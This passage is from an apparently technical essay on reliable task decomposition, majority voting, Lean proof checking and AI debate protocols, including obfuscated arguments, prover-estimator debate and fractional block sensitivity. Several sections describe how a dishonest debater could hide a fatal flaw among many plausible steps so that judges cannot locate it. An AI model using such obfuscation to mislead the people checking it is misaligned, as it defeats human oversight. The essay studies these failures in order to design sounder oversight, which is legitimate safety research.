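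Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, used Condorcet's theorem to compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is clearly better if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons, with no mistakes on the way. If only reaching the truth matters, voting on the premises is still usually more reliable, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more so. They returned to the comparison in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

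For a tree that produces training data, the right reasons matter. If the reviewers reject a paper for bad experiments when the real fault is in the write-up, the verdict is correct, but a model that learns from every node will also learn wrong answers about both the experiments and the write-up. Voting at each node means voting on premises, so this result favours the same design as the arithmetic for 243 leaves.

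### Error rates in trees of language models

Researchers can run a tree of language-model calls hundreds of times and measure each kind of error separately. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, gave the model Llama 3 70B lists of words and asked it to pick out, say, the second letter of each word and join the letters up. The model split the list, solved the short pieces and merged the results. These are the success rates when the worked examples in the prompt came from other kinds of problem:

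| Words in the list | Splitting | Solving a piece | Merging | Whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

On 90-word lists, every kind of step succeeds at least 81 per cent of the time, but the whole answer is right only 11 per cent of the time. The product rule predicts roughly this. For example, a tree with eight pieces and seven merges would succeed with probability 0.90⁸ × 0.81⁷ ≈ 0.10. With worked examples from the same task, the model solved 45 per cent of these lists.

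Splitting never failed in these runs because it only meant cutting a list into shorter lists, so the figures give little evidence about the splits that Wentworth and Byrnes worry about. They do show that combining can be the weakest step even when it requires no judgement.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also proved that, if success rates multiply in this way, splitting can beat a direct attempt only when two conditions hold. The chance of splitting and merging correctly must exceed the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and every piece must be easier than the whole. In the experiment, splitting overtook direct attempts once lists reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words. Success can be higher than the product rule predicts, because the prompt invited the model to fix any mistakes it noticed while merging. In some cases the model ignored a garbled subproblem and solved the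 whole list itself.

A simple upper bound on the chance of failure holds even when errors at different steps are not independent. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove that if a process has at most L steps, and each step has at most a chance ε of failing whatever happened before, the whole process fails with probability at most Lε. The same bound applies to the tasks in a tree. For 485 tasks at 1 per cent each it is 485 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent, but with five votes on every task it is 0.48 per cent. Independence therefore matters mainly among the people who vote on the same task, because it makes their vote much more reliable than one answer.

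Their analysis also covers choosing between answers that do not match. Any consistent preference for the better answer is enough in principle, but a weak one requires many comparisons. If a model picks the better of two answers 55 per cent of the time, their bound gives about 920 independent comparisons to bring the error on that pair down to 1 per cent.

Models can often choose quite well among several attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the small model GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0 per cent in a single attempt. At least one of eight attempts was correct for 79.0 per cent of the bugs, and a procedure in which models criticised and compared the attempts reached 76.4 per cent. Selection could not have exceeded 79.0 per cent, because the remaining bugs had no correct attempt to choose. In a test that held another model's attempts fixed, adding information about the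 surrounding code raised the share of the possible gain that selection captured from 24 to 40 per cent. Selection reduced performance when the comparisons favoured worse answers.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting at every step has had its most striking success on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the twenty-disk puzzle without an error using the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each call to the model received the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned one move and the new positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every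 other.

If each vote is wrong with probability e and all the wrong votes agree, the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

eᵏ / (eᵏ + (1 − e)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three, the chance of a wrong step is about one in a billion, and the chance of any error over the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1 per cent. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand mistakes. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s ln s, much like von Neumann's bundles of wires. If people get 1 per cent of leaves wrong, the formula gives a lead of two for at least a 90 per cent chance of getting every leaf right in the 243-leaf tree. For the same chance with the billion leaves of the ten-by-ten tree, a lead of five is enough, with an average of 5.1 votes per leaf.

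Voting requires small steps. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, two calls would agree only when all hundred matched, and Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Ought's relay had small turns but no vote on each one, so one faulty line of code remained until the end.

The errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. One move took 18 votes before the correct answer was far enough ahead to be accepted. Discarding very long or badly formatted replies, which tend to come from faulty reasoning, reduced this clustering of errors.

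The puzzle also lacks most of what makes a deliberation tree hard. The prompt supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and nobody had to decide how to divide the work. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models did have to divide the work. They proposed ways to split a multiplication, solved the parts and merged them, and other calls voted on the proposals at every stage. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. Multiplication was Ought's original example of a task that splits well, so the result is encouraging but not surprising.

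### Proofs that a computer checks

Voting makes mistakes rare, but a formal proof checker stops wrong steps from getting through at all. A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library Mathlib reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be 17, and the chance of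 a flawless proof would be about four in a hundred million.

Lean applies the weakest-link rule to all of these lines, and the rule's strictness does no harm here. A human judge might reject a sound step out of tiredness or accept an unsound one because the text sounds convincing, but Lean does neither. An AI system can make any number of mistakes while searching for a proof, because Lean will reject them.

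*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses networks with checkers of this kind. In its model, agents may stay silent, checkers may time out and messages may get lost, but checkers never certify anything false. A claim can therefore remain unresolved, but further checking never turns it into a wrong answer.

One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with an error in the third step, where 2k + 2j becomes 2(k + j + 1). Under the weakest-link rule, if several steps pass a check that they fit together, all of them are sound. If they fail, at least one is wrong, and the checker can attribute the failure to the third step only after establishing that the others are sound. Tracing an error may therefore take much more work than confirming many steps with one successful check.

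Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik do not model confidently wrong answers or correlated failures, and most judgements in a deliberation tree are vulnerable to both. A program can check every step of a proof in Lean, so people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement at the top means what mathematicians mean by it. But no program can check even one leaf of a tree for the claim that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

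## Wrong arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

Lean can check 17 million lines, but a human judge can read only a small part of a large argument. Debate was meant to make that part enough to judge the whole. If each claim in a tree follows from the claims directly beneath it, a false conclusion must have at least one false claim directly beneath it. The same is true of every false claim above the leaves, so an honest critic can trace the falsehood down to a leaf that a person can check.

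But the critic has to know which claim is false at each step. Someone who guessed between two claims at each of twenty steps would reach the false leaf about once in a million attempts. When Alice miscounted the primes below 100, Bob could count the primes in each half himself, so he knew which figure to attack. The results showing that debate can solve problems in PSPACE and NEXP assume that debaters have unlimited computing power and so always know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), explain that they never expected this of real AI systems. They hoped that a system could represent a problem in clever ways that would guide it through an argument far too large to write out.

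### Debates about physics

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems about things like an iceberg, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem, so the debate questions were too hard for them to answer alone.

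At first, dishonest debaters could win by dodging questions, changing what their words meant, or making a series of true claims that were misleading together. The researchers added rules against each of these tactics, including cross-examination. But dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and this was the one tactic the researchers had no fix for.

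Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of its very many steps are false. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. At the early branches of the argument tree, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except by checking every node.

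People can know the right answer to a question and still be unable to find the mistake in an argument for a wrong one. A physicist who sees a design for a perpetual motion machine knows immediately that it won't work, because energy is conserved. She may still need days to find which of forty claims about its wheels and weights is false. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often in this position. Experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence rests on advanced concepts and experience.

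The evidence consists of example trees, and the researchers did not measure how often the tactic fooled judges. When a commenter asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, they had not done so systematically. The same commenter noticed that in the debate about the ball, the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over the claims, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

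### A number with no factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Bob, who is honest, says it has prime factors smaller than itself, and Alice says it has none.

Bob can show that he is right without finding a factor. By Fermat's little theorem, if an odd number N is prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, although the test doesn't reveal that 91 = 7 × 13. A computer can run a test of this kind on a 617-digit number in moments. Bob's argument has two parts: the theorem behind the test is true, and it implies that any number that fails the test has smaller factors.

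Alice's argument also has two parts:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The example is clearest if both claims cover only factors up to the number's square root. A product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor in that range, so exactly one of Alice's claims is then false, and she picks X so that either claim is equally likely to be the false one. If the number were 91 and X were 5, the second claim would be false because 7 is a factor of 91.

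Bob knows from his test that one of the claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. The square root of RSA-2048 is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so 1,024 such answers would be enough. A reliable way to identify the false claim would therefore be a way to factor the number. Alice can likewise reply that she doesn't know which part of Bob's proof is wrong, but that her own argument shows one part must be.

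Alice can also divide the range into a million pieces that are equally likely to contain the factor. Each claim that a piece is empty then has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being true, as far as anybody can tell. A judge who treated the claims as independent would give her conclusion a probability of

0.999999¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

although it is certainly false. The claims are not independent, because exactly one of them has to be wrong. If the judge checked a thousand pieces at random, the chance of finding the factor would be one in a thousand.

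### Whether factoring is still hard

The example assumes that nobody can factor RSA-2048 in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and AI has recently helped people factor larger numbers. On 19 September 2026, Weis found the two 135-digit factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number, with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). This was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*), but RSA-2048 remained out of reach of ordinary computers. By the usual estimate for the best published method, factoring it would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

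In November, Google published a paper with an AI system's proof that would improve on the guaranteed limit, dating from 1992, on how fast factoring time grows with the size of the number. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that this is not a practical way to break encryption, since existing methods already seemed to perform about that well.

The position became less certain in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems affected, and Britain's cyber security agency also declined to, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What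 to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not rely on factoring, are probably affected, and that RSA might be fine as a stopgap. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* describes RSA with 4,096-bit numbers, twice as long as RSA-2048, as not believed to be at immediate risk. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

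Nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048, but somebody may have a secret, faster method. If factoring became easy, Bob could name the false half and this example would no longer work. The difficulty would remain for any other question where it is easy to show that a mistake exists but hard to find it, and the arguments about icebergs and balls don't depend on factoring.

### Why an honest argument looks much the same

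Barnes and Christiano don't think Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would succeed. Bob could explain that mathematicians would expect to find a mistake in a short proof about a primality test, whereas nobody would expect to find the factor by chance. The fact that nobody has found a mistake is therefore good evidence for his argument but hardly any for hers. In the physics debates, the two kinds of argument were much harder to tell apart.

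Suppose a judge checks a few steps of a large argument. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. In both cases, one debater says the conclusion can be trusted because a flaw is sufficiently unlikely, and the other says there is probably a flaw somewhere but cannot point to it. The judge could tell the two cases apart by checking enough steps to be sure that the honest argument contains no mistake. But if the judge could check that many steps, the debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every line.

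Honest arguments about the physics questions were also long. Two had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, the honest one put the claim at nearly 100 per cent and the dishonest one put it at 96 per cent. A critic who spreads one mistake evenly over 25 leaves assigns each leaf a doubt of 4 per cent.

Under the debate rules, each debater's score depends on the accuracy of the probabilities they state. Suppose the score is logarithmic, and the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9 per cent while the other gives it 96 per cent. The honest debater then scores higher only if the judge is more than 98.9 per cent sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano likewise found that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask of a layperson.

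The researchers looked for other signs of a dishonest argument. The steps of such an argument are not the reasons the debater reached the conclusion, but this is often true of honest arguments too. An honest expert who reached an answer by intuition has to build a longer argument for a judge who lacks that intuition. Obfuscated arguments are also long, and one wrong step can ruin them, but the same is true of many honest arguments. Mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

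The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But that claim is sometimes false, and the honest debater doesn't always know whether it's true. An expert may also know it only from an intuition about which arguments are sound, and an intuition built from many examples is hard to convey in a debate.

### What is left for debate and amplification

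Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it has the same problem. One of the researchers wrote, in reply to a commenter, that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model cannot answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks a model whether each of the million pieces contains a factor. The model can't find the factor, so its best guess is that every piece is empty. It is right 999,999 times, and the person who combines the answers wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Asking five times about each piece does not help, because the best guess stays the same. Somebody may have to unpack the whole tree of questions to distinguish it from one with a good split and a right answer.

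Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a flaw if there were one. A small argument can meet this condition. If one step in 100 is false, twenty random checks find it about a fifth of the time, which may be enough to discourage lying over many rounds of training. The same number of checks would find one false step in a million only once in 50,000 debates.

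The other way is for the argument to be robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many steps are wrong. Suppose that a conclusion can be false only if at least a tenth of the steps beneath it are false. Thirty random checks then find a false step with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96,

whether the argument has a thousand steps or a billion.

Debate may therefore still help people verify arguments that they could not understand alone, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computing power used in training. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the complexity class MA, which contains problems where one side writes out a proof of manageable length and the judge checks it using random numbers. This is much less than the original hope. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are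 small or robust enough. For those decisions, developers would have to find a class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably locate, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it in each case.

### A formal version and a possible test

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows where this difficulty arises in a mathematical model of debate. It starts with a case in which debate works very well. Alice wants to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, using a method that requires some human judgements, such as whether a study has clear flaws. She writes out every step and predicts what a person would say for each judgement. Bob can redo every step, so he can point to one that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that one. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the review is, and the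 honest side needs little more computing power than the review itself takes.

But a version in which a person can judge every step may be too long to write. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in a thousand steps, each using a shortcut she has learned, and justifying each shortcut to a person would take a thousand steps. The full argument would then have a million steps. To avoid writing them all, Alice could write only the thousand shortcuts and then expand one that Bob doubts, which makes 2,000 steps in all.

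This fails if Alice uses shortcuts for questions whose answers neither system knows. She can answer all thousand anyway and get exactly one wrong. Bob doesn't know which one to pick, so somebody has to expand all of them, and the argument is back to a million steps. Alice's claims about the ranges that might contain a factor of a large number have this form, and at most two of them are false, one for each prime factor.

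Bob might still be able to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she lacks. He can choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy wrongly says that the range contains no factor, he has caught it lying. The 2024 analysis calls such a question a trapdoor instance. It is useful only if Bob can make one and Alice can't distinguish it from the questions in the real debate.

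For some problems, making a question with a known answer is as hard as answering one. In a proof-of-work puzzle, like those that Bitcoin miners solve, the task is to find an input that makes a scrambling function produce a required output. Bob can't easily prepare such a puzzle with a known solution unless he can choose the required output. If he can choose it, he only has to pick an input and see what output the function produces.

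Another commenter objected that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". Bob would then have to argue that his question was about as hard as the ones in the debate, so her failure to answer it was a reason to doubt her confident answers in the debate. One of the researchers admitted that they did not know how to make this argument precise. They were working on a different protocol, prover-estimator debate, which avoids the problem for some arguments.

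### How common such arguments are

A simpler proposal is to hold a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had considered this the obvious next step, but they worried that an expert might find it hard to defend her reasons for suspicion. For example, years of solving physics problems may have taught her that a certain approach makes things messy.

Obfuscated arguments may also be hard to build in many fields. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that a dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere, and people may be able to tell when it is difficult. For example, a false translation from a language that only the AI system understands might soon contradict itself.

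One of the researchers replied that weaker versions are probably common. Asked for the best bridge design, Alice can offer the best one she has found so far, though she may know that more work would uncover better ones. Bob can win such a debate if he has more time or computing power, so developers could check whether the answer changes when they give him more of either. This would not work for factoring, where even a great deal of extra effort may find nothing.

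Barnes has since become less sure that people can build obfuscated arguments for any claim. She also thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more robust arguments from independent lines of evidence. Both points are reasons to doubt that the problem is universal, though nobody has shown that it is rare.

Later experiments have not settled the question. One of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate has said that the follow-up studies, on debate and on other ways of supervising AI systems, lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. People may also be worse at this tactic than AI systems would be, so an experiment in which human debaters fail to use it is weak evidence that it will not arise in training. Barnes would like to see studies that test whether well-trained judges who study each case in depth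 reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. Debate could pass that test and still fail whenever a dishonest debater used an obfuscated argument, as long as few of them did.

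## How far a conclusion depends on each of its parts

Suppose that Alice has to defend a statistical assumption in a research paper, and everyone has agreed to accept it if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of them do. Bob picks one of these supporting papers at random and examines it. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most half of the papers really support the assumption, so she has miscounted at least a sixth of the whole field. All the miscounted papers are among the two thirds that Bob picks from, so he finds one with probability at least

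(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten checks of this kind would catch her about 94 per cent of the time, however many papers the field has.

Suppose, in an example from Li and colleagues, that Alice says 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn the result, but checking one at random has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob can't be sure unless he examines them all. Li and colleagues' version of debate doesn't require this, because Bob wins immediately if he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the answers it depends on.

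### Measuring sensitivity

Their measure is fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, which comes from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. It depends on both the aggregation rule and Alice's answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing her answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. If 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, but if 66 do, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of them.

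Suppose a saboteur must overturn the conclusion every time by changing some of Alice's answers, but wants to change each individual answer as rarely as possible. If ε is the lowest limit the saboteur can keep to on how often any one answer is changed, then ρ = 1/ε. With 50 supporting papers out of 99, the saboteur changes one of the 50 at random, so each is changed one time in 50 and ρ is 50. With two thirds in support, the saboteur has to change a quarter of the supporting papers every time, so ρ is 4.

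Formally, the saboteur gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and ρ is the largest total that the weights can reach:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, a standard problem of maximising or minimising a sum within linear limits. For a majority vote among 99 papers, the answer is the number of supporting papers divided by the number that would have to be wrong.

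| Papers said to support the claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

(The value for 66 papers is just under 4 because 99 is an odd number.)

Under the weakest-link rule, ρ = n when Alice says that all n steps hold, because any false step would overturn her conclusion. If she says that the argument fails because its seventeenth step is false, Bob only has to check that step, so ρ = 1.

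A conclusion's sensitivity is high when many parts could each overturn it and nobody knows which of them to check. Sensitivity is lowest when the conclusion depends entirely on one part, because the person checking it knows where to look.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

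Bob can use these weights to choose a subclaim to check without knowing which of Alice's answers are wrong. He picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so her wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

The weights can be unequal. Suppose a medicine counts as effective if the pills in the trials contained the right drug and at least two of three trials found a benefit. Alice says that the pills contained the right drug and that all three trials found a benefit. Her conclusion fails if the claim about the pills is false or if the claims about any two trials are false. The best weights are 1 for the pills and ½ for each trial, so ρ is 2.5. Bob should check the pills 40 per cent of the time and each trial 20 per cent of the time.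 Whichever way the conclusion fails, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of finding a false claim.

### A debate with a limit on sensitivity

Li and colleagues turn this into a protocol for a whole tree:

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each one. Her answers must imply the answer she is defending, or she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
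4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using the weights from the dual, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

If Alice's first answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of picking another wrong answer. Over d levels, he therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Running about ρᵈ debates, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, makes it very unlikely that he never catches her.

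For a tree with 99 subclaims at each split, three levels and a ρ of 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false answer. Repeating it 293 times raises the chance to at least 99 per cent. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If every split used the weakest-link rule instead, ρ would be 99 and the protocol would save no work compared with checking every leaf.

An honest Alice wins every debate if she knows the right answers and a way to split the question within the limit, and if the person at the leaf never makes a mistake. If that person is wrong 1 per cent of the time, Alice has about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. Deciding each leaf by a majority vote of five independent judges would reduce that chance to about 0.3 per cent.

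Bob's calculation could also be impractical if the rule is complicated, because the linear program has a condition for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims can form more than 10²⁹ different sets. For a majority vote, Bob can use symmetry to get the answer immediately. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple.

### Two earlier protocols

The protocol builds on two others. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, the method behind the caffeine review described earlier. This method requires little work from the person but much more from the debaters. In the three-level tree, one human judgement is enough, but Alice must first write out all 970,299 leaves and Bob must check them. The method is therefore limited to arguments short enough to write out in full.

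The debate rules also allow for disagreement between people. Alice might predict that three quarters of people would say a study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. Over a long argument, errors too small to notice at any one step could add up. The theorem therefore requires that changing every probability by at most δ changes the final one by at most Kδ, for some fixed K.

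The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. It can still be enormous. Even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

samples of the disputed judgement. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than practice requires, but a number of judgements that stays constant can still be too large to collect.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol that does not require the full argument. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns points if his estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next in the direction she predicted, or if the human judge's final decision shows that his estimate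 was wrong in that direction. Later rounds are worth more points, so showing that Bob was inconsistent or wrong in a late round makes up for Alice's earlier losses.

Bob can defend himself against a flaw that neither he nor Alice can find. Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among a hundred, and Bob gives each a 1 per cent chance of being false. Alice can only guess which one is false. The one she picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If she does the same at the next level, his error is about one in ten thousand.

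An honest Alice can also win. If Bob wrongly rejects her conclusion, he has to keep giving false estimates until a person contradicts him, or switch to accurate ones and become inconsistent. This argument fails if he can justify a large error about the conclusion with tiny errors about the subclaims, so Alice needs a stable split. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

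The original definition of stability mistakenly used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of its overall probability, which invalidated the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and became coauthors of the revised paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Under the corrected definition, a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

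If Alice has no stable way to split her claim into subclaims, she loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still reach the wrong answer on a particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and he responds to it. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is over a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 99.

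The October 2026 protocol handles the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. Each side does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does (honesty is a dominant strategy), and this holds for every individual question. Bob no longer has to estimate whether any subclaim is true, because the weights depend only on the rule and Alice's answers.

### Why more efficient debates need more assumptions

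Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better, even if Bob is honest and he and the judge work together, see the whole tree and can ask Alice anything. Suppose that every node has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that Bob and the judge check no more than m leaves. There is then always a set of leaves whose answers would overturn the conclusion, but Bob and the judge have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of checking any of them. If they check none of them, they can't distinguish a false conclusion from a true one.

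To be right 99 per cent of the time, the checker needs at least 0.98ρᵈ judgements. In the example with three levels and a ρ of 4, that is 63, compared with the 293 debates above. This minimum includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate uses only one human judgement, but it doesn't get below the minimum because Bob still has to evaluate the leaves.

The proof assumes that all the leaf questions are different and that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn the answer to a question is to ask a person. Doing better requires assuming that human judgements follow some pattern.

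*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single AI system that proves its answer to a judge, with no opponent. One of its results assumes that the judgements follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and two different parabolas of the form y = ax² + bx + c meet at most twice. A wrong curve therefore differs from the right one almost everywhere, and one random check will nearly always expose the error. If human judgements were this regular, the judge would need only one of them, at least against a system with limited computing power.

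Chen and colleagues see this as a first step towards judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a pattern. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could, in effect, read the code behind human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

Their other results keep the black box but require robust arguments, like those described earlier. If the conclusion stays the same when any fraction ε of the human answers changes, about 1/ε checks are enough in the simplest case. This condition is stricter than a limit on ρ. In the example where two thirds of papers support a claim, about a sixth of all the answers would have to change to change the conclusion, which suggests six checks. Bob needs only four on average, because he doesn't check papers that Alice already counts against herself.

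### Which judgements have low sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. A literature review is a good example. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, the conclusion would still hold without quite a few of them. If only 51 of 99 do, the protocol will probably reject the conclusion, and a careful reviewer would hesitate too. A review with a small ρ can still be wrong. If companies never published their failed trials, for example, the drug could be useless even if every answer about the published ones were correct.

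A legal verdict is a mixed case. To convict someone of stealing a bicycle, a court might need to find that the defendant took it, that it belonged to someone else and that the defendant meant to keep it. All three must hold, so ρ at the top is 3. If a vote among pieces of evidence settled each point, with two thirds in favour, Bob would catch an unfounded conviction in at least one debate in twelve. To defend an acquittal, Alice has to name only one point that fails, so ρ at the top is 1. But courts don't settle points by counting pieces of evidence. A single recording can outweigh ten witnesses, and lawyers may not agree in advance on how much weight to give it.

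Contracts are much more sensitive to their individual parts than verdicts are. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas. If a contract is acceptable only when all thousand of its passages are acceptable, ρ is 1,000.

Safety arguments often have the same form, because a system is safe only if nothing important goes wrong. If an argument depends on 200 claims, each that a particular hazard is under control, one false claim could make the conclusion false. Statistical evidence helps less than one might hope. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests to show that an AI system misbehaves in fewer than 10 per cent of them. If Alice reports 100 failures, her conclusion is wrong only if she mislabelled at least 900 of the other 9,900 tests, so ρ is 11. If the limit is 1 per cent and she reports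 ten failures, 90 mislabelled tests are enough, and ρ is 111. Each time the standard becomes ten times stricter, ρ grows about tenfold.

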